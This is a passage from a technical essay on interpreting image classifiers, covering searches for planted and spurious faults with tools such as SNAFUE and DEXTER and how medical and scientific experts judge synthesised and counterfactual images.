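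A guess that misses the planted fault may still identify something the network learned. One fault made the network answer "punching bag" for images containing a potted plant, and the entrant using SNAFUE guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. Boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, so the network may well have learned that association too, from ordinary photographs. The competition counts this guess as wrong, but it could still reveal a spurious feature.

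The organisers conclude that tools can now help people rediscover all the patches and objects, but that the styles are still hard to identify. The multiple-choice scores can't show whether this is because current tools can't draw a style clearly or because people can't recognise one when they see it.

### Faults that nobody planted

When nobody has planted a fault, there is no known fault to check the results against. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, used activation maximization to look for possible sources of bias in trained image classifiers. Suppose such a search produced hands in the images for "hammer" and fences in those for "llama". A network could plausibly learn these associations, since people photograph hammers in use and llamas in enclosures.

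Inspection would suggest that the fence raises the llama score, but the fence could be enough on its own to make the network classify an image as a llama, or it could add only a little to a score that already depends on the animal. To find out, someone would need to test the network on photographs of llamas in open fields and of fences without llamas. If it labels the llamas correctly and doesn't label the empty fences as llamas, the fence does little harm. Someone would also need to decide whether the hand is a spurious feature, because a person might reasonably use a grip as a clue that an object is a tool.

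*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) asked crowd workers to judge five units per class from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, using the photographs that activated each unit most. The workers marked a unit as core if it seemed to respond to the object itself, and as spurious if it seemed to respond to something that merely accompanies the object. *DEXTER* reports that all five units were marked as spurious for 15 classes, including "snorkel", "seat belt" and "dog sled".

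These labels are useful because they cover many classes and distinguish what a unit detects from whether that feature is proper evidence for the class. But they have the same weaknesses as any interpretation based on exemplars, and a class whose top five units are all labeled core may still depend on a spurious feature detected by its sixth unit.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus and colleagues, 2023) goes further by testing the features a person picked out. The researchers split the penultimate activations for each class into components, each a mixture of units, and a person looked for suspicious components by inspecting images for each one. They then found that real photographs containing the suspected feature but not the object could still trigger the class. Suppressing the confirmed components reduced the reliance on them without retraining.

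Suppose that a photograph of an empty fence gives "llama" a score of 7, of which 6 comes from the fence component, while the next best class scores 4. Removing the fence component lowers the llama score to 1, so the network no longer answers "llama". It still recognises a large llama that contributes 8 without the fence. But it now misses a distant llama that contributes only 3, because the next best class scores 4. An engineer should therefore measure how many correct answers are lost by suppressing the component, as well as how many mistakes are prevented.

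SNAFUE tests a network differently, by pasting real images into photographs and recording how the network classifies the results. Casper and colleagues used it on a ResNet-18 with no planted faults. Pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify the image as "carton", and pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle could make it choose "tricycle". They attribute both errors to biases in the training data. SNAFUE also found working examples for all nine such combinations that they knew of from earlier research, which had relied on people interpreting images and on trial and error.

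Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of the pasted images succeeded at least half of the time. The same was true of 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the target class, so the unrelated images were surprisingly effective. When the two classes were unrelated, such as clothing and traffic, only one of 1,000 images reached that level. A person is needed only at the end, to name what the successful images have in common.

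An engineer who already has a candidate such as "fence" can also test a concept direction for it, as TextCAVs does. She would usually get this direction by training a probe, as for faceted visualization. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction captures the intended concept, because a probe that relies on things that accompany the concept can be nearly as accurate as one that detects the concept itself. Her "fence" direction could partly represent grass, so she should visualise it and test it on fences without grass.

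### DEXTER: looking for faults through words

*DEXTER* replaces much of the looking with reading. It searches for a text prompt whose pictures activate a class, so the result already contains words that a person can check. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a sentence such as "a picture of a ..." with one or more blanks, and put an adjustable list of numbers in front of it.
2. Have BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, choose a word for each one.
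3. Pass the sentence to Stable Diffusion, which draws a picture.
4. Run the picture through the classifier under study and see how probable it finds the target class.
5. Trace the gradient back through all of these steps and adjust the list of numbers, leaving the four networks involved unchanged.

Choosing a word is normally a jump that blocks the gradient, so the program uses an approximation that lets the gradient pass through the choice. The signal is still weak after such a long chain. DEXTER therefore minimises

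$$-\log P(c \mid \text{picture}) \;-\; \sum_i \log s_i(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the word that has worked best so far in blank $i$, judged by its average result, and $s_i(y_i)$ is the probability BERT gives it. The second term pulls the search towards words that have already done well.

The most convincing result comes from Waterbirds, a dataset with a known flaw: most photographs of water birds have water in the background and most photographs of land birds have land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. DEXTER found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the water birds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the land birds. All of these words describe the background rather than the bird.

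The researchers then used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the same training used the true groups. This result is good evidence that the words were right, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures.

The comparison on *Salient ImageNet* is harder to interpret. It used the 15 classes with five spurious units and 15 with five core units. For each class, Stable Diffusion drew 100 pictures from each kind of prompt, and the score is the percentage that the classifier assigned to the class:

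| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

DEXTER's advantage over the plain class name comes almost entirely from the spurious classes, which fits the idea that its prompts supply the background the classifier relies on. But the score doesn't measure whether DEXTER's words match what the crowd workers marked, and the results vary widely between classes.

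In another experiment, the researchers added visual details from DEXTER's written reports to the class name in the prompt. The average score rose from 65% to 81%, with gains in 20 classes, losses in three and no change in seven. For "puck", adding ice hockey to the prompt raised the score from 0 to 79%. The researchers take such gains as evidence that the reports reflect the classifier. But some of the gains could occur because the added details make the prompt less ambiguous, so that Stable Diffusion draws a hockey puck rather than some other kind.

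In the user study, 100 crowd workers compared DEXTER's and DiffExplainer's pictures with photographs on which a heatmap marked where a unit responded. They chose "no similarity" less often for DEXTER. They more often saw a shared meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and a shared shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. The study is a useful measure of how much the pictures resemble the photographs, but the workers didn't have to find a fault.

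The same people rated reports on two classifiers that guessed whether someone was in their twenties or their fifties. The training data for one contained too many young men and older women. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reports on this classifier averaged 4.20 and 4.10, and those on the balanced classifier averaged 3.89 and 3.88. But each question told people whether the bias was there before they read the report, so they could judge only whether the report agreed with the answer, not whether they would have found it themselves.

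The reports also show that a true finding can be hard to pick out. The report on people in their twenties lists the excess of men third, as a "slight focus", after warnings about skin tone and idealised facial features, which nobody had deliberately introduced. Those warnings could be true of the classifier or could come from biases in Stable Diffusion or the language model. A reader who didn't already know that the excess of men was the true finding would have no reason to choose it over the other two.

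### Hits, misses and false alarms

People's success in these studies depended heavily on what they were looking for. With the better tools, 71% to 80% recognised an everyday object among eight options, and researchers named 15 of 20 secret objects without options. For styles, no tool averaged more than 27%. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be strongly learned, so real ones may be harder to find. In the survey, the tools were also given the class each fault led to, whereas an engineer with an ImageNet network would have 1,000 classes to search.

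False alarms are much less well measured. Every question in the survey had a correct answer, so nobody could report a fault in a network that had none. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion*, notes that methods for reconstructing triggers can mistake adversarial noise for a trigger and so flag clean networks.

Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 classes have a serious spurious feature, and a search finds half of them but also flags 10% of the sound classes. It reports 10 real faults and 98 false ones. The list is still useful, since testing 108 classes with interventions is much less work than testing 1,000, but no entry should count as a finding until it has been tested.

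An empty search is also easy to misread. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a fault before the search, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is a fault becomes

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With $\pi = 50\%$, $h = 50\%$ and $f = 10\%$, this probability is about 36%, so the engineer has learned only a little. With a hit rate of 90%, it falls to 10%. If the tools can't show that kind of fault, so that the hit rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, it stays at 50%, however carefully she looked. Repeating the search with similar tools helps less than one might hope, because they tend to miss the same things. All nine tools missed most of the styles.

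But she can estimate her hit rate. A colleague could plant faults like the ink in several copies of the network, mix in some clean copies, and give them all to the people who will examine the real one. If they find nine of ten planted faults and rarely flag a clean copy, then finding nothing in the hospital's network would be decent evidence against a fault of that kind. It would still be little evidence against faults that don't resemble the planted ones.

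## Working with medical and scientific experts

An engineer can see without help that a fence isn't part of a llama, but needs a specialist even to notice that a feature is odd when judging it takes medical or scientific training. For example, someone who has never read a mammogram can't tell whether a white speck is a harmless calcium deposit or a possible sign of cancer. Specialists often share a standard vocabulary, so the engineer can compare their readings with something outside the network.

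In the studies below, specialists or researchers judged finished images. Those judgements influenced the search only when researchers tuned their settings by eye.

### Naming the units of mammogram networks

Radiologists describe breast images with a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, asked how much of this vocabulary reappears inside networks that were never taught it. They took four image classifiers pretrained on photographs and trained them further to decide whether a patch of a mammogram contained a malignant lesion, using only the labels "positive" and "negative". On held-out patches, the classifiers' area under the ROC curve was between 0.86 and 0.89.

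For each unit in a late layer, the researchers collected the held-out patches that activated it most, rather than synthesising images, and highlighted the region responsible. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors of the paper, then reviewed lists of 40 to 50 units in a web survey. For each unit, they formed a first guess from a few patches, then opened a page with more patches and the whole mammogram around each. On the survey form, they recorded whether the images showed a recognisable phenomenon and how it related to breast cancer.

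The comparison with BI-RADS covered 134 units. All four networks had units that responded to advanced cancers, large benign masses, and obvious calcifications. Many units responded to subtler signs, such as spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge of a mass), dense tissue, and architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern). Other units had no clear connection with cancer, and some responded to a mix of phenomena, such as masses and calcifications.

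This is good evidence that the networks learned some of the distinctions radiologists use, but it is hard to tell how many. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 134 units matched a BI-RADS term, or how often the three readers agreed. They also chose some of the units on each list because their top patches mostly contained cancer. If 30% of a layer's units responded to signs of cancer, and half of a list were units chosen for such signs while the rest were typical of the layer, 65% of the units on the list would respond to them. Radiologists also naturally describe tissue in the words they use every day, so some of the overlap with BI-RADS comes from the readers.

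One unit responded to the pectoral muscle, for which the researchers list no BI-RADS category. The muscle isn't a sign of cancer, but a unit that responds to it could still help the network, for example to locate the breast tissue in the image. The network could also be using the muscle as a shortcut, if it appears more often in patches with cancer. The radiologists could identify the muscle, but finding out how the network uses it would require an intervention.

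*DeepMiner* (2018), the group's follow-up, moved from finding interpretable units to explaining how a network classifies mammograms. A mistake in naming a unit would carry over into any explanation that uses the name.

### Synthesising images for medical networks

Activation maximization is supposed to separate a mass from the tissue that usually surrounds it, which a highlighted region can't do. Carloni tried it on chest X-rays with VGG16, a network pretrained on photographs. One version learned to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and another learned to tell men from women. Carloni hoped the images generated from the second version would show how a network can recover a patient's sex from an anonymised scan.

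Networks with only the last layer retrained classified findings correctly 66.8% of the time and sex 79.8% of the time. Retraining every layer raised these figures to 69.0% and 95.8%, but the synthesised images became more abstract, and Carloni could not tell from them what indicated the patient's sex.

He summarises this as accuracy rising while interpretability falls. Another explanation seems at least as likely. When the earlier layers are frozen, the network still represents X-rays using features it learned from photographs, and the search produces images of those features. These images may look more familiar without being any more informative about X-rays. Carloni also doesn't describe any test in which radiologists read the images, and a radiologist might have recognised more in them.

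### Why priors made for photographs fail

Carloni points out that medical images resemble one another. His average of more than 86,000 chest X-rays still looks like a chest X-ray, with the spine in the middle, a dark lung on each side and the collarbones above, while an average of 86,000 photographs would be a blur. The features that distinguish lung diseases are therefore small departures from a nearly constant picture. X-rays are also grey, and medical collections are often small, so a network has less to learn from.

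Smoothness penalties suit photographs but can suppress small medical signs, such as specks of calcium. A common version adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A single pixel one step brighter than its surroundings adds 4 to the penalty, because it differs from four neighbours. A 10-by-10 square of such pixels adds 40, or 0.4 per pixel. The penalty per pixel is therefore ten times as high for a speck of calcium as for a mass, so a search for an image that activates a calcification unit may return something that looks more like a mass.

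Carloni replaced these assumptions with assumptions about X-rays. He added four penalties:

- one for differences between the left and right halves
- one for brightness values that don't follow the spread found in the average X-ray
- one for a mixture of coarse and fine detail unlike the average X-ray's
- one for noise unlike the grain of an X-ray, where the variance of the brightness in a small area roughly equals its mean

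He couldn't find a good balance between them, and the images were generally no easier to interpret.

Part of the trouble may be that such penalties describe what X-rays have in common, while disease is a departure from it. Suppose an image has two pixels, one for each lung, and a unit $x_1 - x_2$ responds when the first lung is brighter than the second, as it might be with fluid on one side. With the plain size penalty from earlier sections, the search returns $(1, -1)$. A symmetry penalty of $\tfrac{s}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$ shrinks the difference between the pixels to

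$$x_1 - x_2 = \frac{2}{1 + 2s}$$

With $s = 1$ the image is about $(0.33, -0.33)$, and with $s = 4$ it is about $(0.11, -0.11)$, which is nearly uniform grey. A unit $x_1 + x_2$, which responds to both lungs together, keeps its image of $(1, 1)$ for any $s$. The penalty therefore hides the one-sided disease without changing the image of the anatomy.

### Brain scans with known and unknown features

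Activation maximization can work on medical scans when the feature is compact and looks the same every time. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) drew artificial lesions onto about half of 136,080 brain scan slices. The lesions were blurred circles in one version and sharp squares in the other. A small network trained on each version detected the lesions with more than 99% accuracy. By the third layer, the activation maximization images for the square-lesion network were full of nearly square rectangles, and those for the other network included a honeycomb of round shapes.

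The same researchers trained a third network to tell men's brains from women's. It reached 92% accuracy, but its images were blurrier and remained ambiguous. Eitel and colleagues suggest that this network had not finished learning, and that unclear images could be a sign of this. It did have much less data, with 1,854 whole scans. But the differences it uses may also be spread thinly over the brain, in which case even a perfect image would contain nothing a neurologist could name. Researchers could help separate these explanations by planting a faint, widespread difference in the scans and checking whether it appears in the images.

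Recognizing the lesions was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers had drawn them and knew what to look for, unlike the participants in the planted-fault survey. Rotating, shifting and resizing the image between steps removes speckle from photographs, but here it also left artefacts at the image's edges, which an expert could mistake for anatomy in a brain scan.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied activation maximization to networks that outline tumours in MRI scans. Besides jitter and smoothing, they used a penalty that pulls the image towards the average scan in the dataset. As they increased its weight, the image became elliptical, like a brain. That outline comes from the average scan and would appear for any unit. Together, the penalties produced distinct shapes instead of repeating noise, but Natekar and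 colleagues say it isn't clear that the shapes reflect what a unit detects. No clinicians took part, and the researchers say radiologists would have to help decide which penalties give medically useful images.

Real scans revealed more about the same networks than the synthesised images did. When Natekar and colleagues highlighted the places where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, they found single units that marked the whole tumour, the swelling around it, or the brain's white and grey matter, even though white and grey matter weren't labelled in the training data. The units therefore responded to recognisable structures that the synthesised images failed to show clearly. This suggests that the fault lies at least partly in the search and its priors rather than in the networks.

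### Changing a patient's own image

A counterfactual image starts from a real scan and changes it until the classifier gives a different answer, keeping the change as small as possible:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = \tilde{y}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $d$ measures how far the new image is from it, $C$ is the classifier, and $\tilde{y}$ is the desired answer. The method closely resembles activation maximization that starts from a real image. It stops once the classifier's answer flips, so the new image doesn't have to be extreme. It also suits radiologists, who often compare two scans of the same patient.

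Suppose a classifier reports disease when $3x_1 + x_2$ reaches 10, and a patient's two-pixel image is $(2, 2)$, which scores 8. The nearest image that reaches 10 is $(2.6, 2.2)$. The first pixel has changed three times as much as the second, which matches their weights in the classifier.

With real images, the smallest change is usually adversarial speckle, so most methods let a generator network make the change. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, did this for three conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and partial collapse of a lung. They built on StylEx, a method by Lang and colleagues (2021) that trains a generator together with the classifier's answers and then changes the generator's internal settings one at a time. For images of this size there are 3,040 settings. Atad and colleagues instead found the main directions in which the settings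 vary together, and kept eight. For each direction $v$, they computed the average change in the classifier's score over $n$ images,

$$\bar{\Delta}(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \Big[ C\big(G(E(x) + d\,v)\big) - C(x) \Big]$$

where $E$ turns an X-ray into generator settings, $G$ turns settings back into an X-ray, and $d$ is now the size of the step. They then tried the most influential directions on each image until the answer flipped. This worked for 91% to 95% of the images, about as often as with StylEx's search, and took five minutes instead of 12 hours.

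Radiologists from the researchers' university hospital listed the main and secondary signs of each condition before they judged any images. The researchers took ten X-rays that the classifier had called healthy and moved each one along the three most influential directions. After each move, the radiologists recorded which of the listed signs had appeared. Most of the main signs appeared, such as a wider heart for the first condition.

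Writing the list first was a good precaution, but Atad and colleagues describe no control images. They could have mixed in X-rays moved along a direction that hardly affects the classifier. If the radiologists had found the same signs in those, the signs would have reflected the generator rather than the classifier.

The images also changed in ways that aren't part of the disease. In one example, a pacemaker appeared in a healthy chest as the classifier's answer moved towards an enlarged heart, and the researchers report a similar association with age. Doctors implant pacemakers in people already diagnosed with heart problems, so a classifier that relies on pacemakers may do badly on the patients who need a first diagnosis. Age is harder to judge because older people do have more heart disease, but a radiologist would want the classifier to measure the heart.

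### What seven doctors saw

In *Mediffusion*, Kaleta, Skierś and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier and a diffusion model as one network, so the two share most of their internal features. To remove a disease from an X-ray, the program adds a moderate amount of noise, then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient steers the result away from the disease. Steering the other way adds a disease to a healthy X-ray.

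The researchers checked the results with CheXNet, a separate classifier. These are its average scores for four of the eight conditions, when only 2% of the training images had labels:

| Condition | Diseased original | After removal | Healthy original | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
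| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Scores for the other conditions changed much less, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average. A pneumothorax was much easier to add than to remove, possibly because CheXNet also responds to something the edits left in place, such as the drain doctors insert to treat it.

Physicians had drawn boxes around the diseased areas in some of the X-rays. For most conditions, the pixels inside the boxes changed more than those outside. This is some evidence that the model was not relying on a gross shortcut elsewhere in the picture, but this comparison would not detect one inside the box.

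Seven doctors then compared original and altered X-rays. Each saw ten X-rays with a disease removed and ten with one added by *Mediffusion*, and the same number from a version steered by a separately trained classifier, for 280 assessments in all. They rated how visible the named disease was in the altered image compared with the original. They found the changes more noticeable with *Mediffusion*, for both removals and additions. In interviews, all but one said they would accept a less accurate model if it were more explainable.

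These ratings show that the edits, unlike the synthesised X-rays, look like disease to doctors, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful to the classifier. A classifier that has learned little about pneumonia should produce a weak or odd change, so a less convincing picture may be the more faithful one. The survey also named the disease each time, so nothing prompted doctors to report a pacemaker or anything else unexpected. An open question, such as "What else has changed?", would have helped.

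### Is the change the classifier's or the generator's?

The generator could have added the pacemaker, just as a generator might add ink beside dark lesions, while the classifier responds only to the heart. The radiologists would see the same picture whether or not the classifier responds to the pacemaker.

Suppose the generator used with the two-pixel classifier, $3x_1 + x_2$, can only draw images whose pixels are equal. Starting from $(2, 2)$, the nearest such image that reaches 10 is $(2.5, 2.5)$, which suggests that both pixels matter equally. A classifier with the weights reversed, $x_1 + 3x_2$, gets the same counterfactual, so the doctor can't tell from it which pixel matters more.

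Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generators on these grounds and avoid them entirely. For a brain scan that the classifier calls tumour-free, their program works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls a tumour.
2. Look up the smallest set of pixels in that scan that accounts for the answer. The program has found these sets in advance by covering parts of each scan and seeing when the answer changes.
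3. Place a small rectangle on the tumour-free scan, at the position of those pixels.
4. Move the brightness values inside the rectangle, step by step, towards the values of those pixels.
5. Stop when the classifier answers "tumour". If it never does, try a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the outline of the changed area.

They tested this on 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and measured how visible each change was with LPIPS. Under a fairly strict limit, the better of their two variants changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain slices. Under a looser limit, it changed the answer for 67% of the skin lesions. The two generator methods they compared it with usually changed the answer too, but altered the images far more. On skin lesions, the generators succeeded more often once large changes were allowed.

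A further comparison supports their objection. The images from one generator resembled one another more than the originals did, as if it had made much the same change to every patient's image. A doctor who looked at one generated image at a time could easily mistake that change for a finding about the classifier.

Even without a generator, outside data still influences the images, because the program fills a rectangle with brightness values from another patient's scan. The bigger problem is that the images are harder to interpret. A faint grey patch that flips the classifier's answer shows how the classifier behaves, but a radiologist may have nothing to say about it, as with the speckle from a search without a prior. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not imitate disease. They haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

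Their method lets a clinician choose where the change goes, although the program chose in these experiments. For the hospital's skin-lesion network, a dermatologist could mark the plain skin beside a mole. If a small change there turned "benign" into "malignant", the network would be sensitive to something outside the lesion, and nobody would have to wonder whether a generator had put it there.

Researchers who want to keep a generator can test its influence by holding it fixed and swapping the classifier. The doctors' survey for *Mediffusion* came close to this in comparing two sets of images made by the same diffusion model but steered by different classifiers. The doctors saw different amounts of change in the two sets, so the generator alone can't explain the results. However, the steering also worked differently in the two versions, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference.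 A cleaner test would add a classifier trained on shuffled labels, because any disease that appears under its steering must come from the generator.

### Letting measured responses decide

In neuroscience, researchers can test a synthesised image without asking anyone what it shows. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, treated small cubes of the human brain, called voxels, as the units. A computer can't run gradient ascent on a brain, so they first built a stand-in. Six people had watched two hours of film clips in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The researchers ran the same clips through Inception V3, an image classifier, and recorded about 78,000 activations from 21 of its layers. They then fitted weights $\beta$ for each voxel so that its response to an image $x$ was approximately

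$$\beta^\top f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ holds the activations. They could now maximise this predicted response with an ordinary search, using random transformations and the Fourier parameterisation.

They subtracted the average weights of the regions under study from each region's weights before maximising the prediction, because many parts of the visual cortex respond to the same things. Suppose one region weighs contrast and faces at $(4, 2)$, and another weighs them at $(4, 0)$. The average is $(4, 1)$, which leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The first region's image will usefully show a face and no particular contrast. The second region's image will avoid faces, although that region ignores them. A reader who didn't know about the subtraction could conclude that faces suppress the second region.

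The researchers made images for five regions: an early visual area and areas known for responding to objects, faces, bodies and scenes. The images for the face area contained recognisable parts of faces, and those for the scene area looked like scenes. The researchers then showed the images to people in a scanner. In both people whose results they report separately, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for any other region. If the target made no difference, the chance of a result this strong would be about 0.7% per person, treating the regions as independent.

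The individual comparisons are less decisive, with a statistically significant difference in three regions for one person and only in the face area for the other. But each comparison used about 20 measurements, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the images failed. In a further experiment, Shinkle and Lescroart made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The early visual area and the areas for faces and bodies each responded significantly more to the images made for that area, and the scene area showed a nonsignificant difference in the same direction.

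This is a stronger test than checking the activation in an artificial network, where the search has already increased that activation. Here the search used only the stand-in, so the brain could have responded differently. The study didn't compare the images with photographs, though, so it can't show whether a good photograph of a face would have activated the face area more strongly. The scans could confirm that an image activated a region, but not which part of the image did it. The descriptions of what the images contain are still the researchers' own, as they acknowledge.

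The images for single voxels also suggested a new hypothesis to test. Shinkle and Lescroart found that the images for a patch of voxels behind a known scene area resembled upright bodies. The images for another patch looked like scenes, and other researchers had recently reported a scene area in the same place. Nobody has reported a body area where the first patch lies, and Shinkle and Lescroart say that it needs its own experiment.
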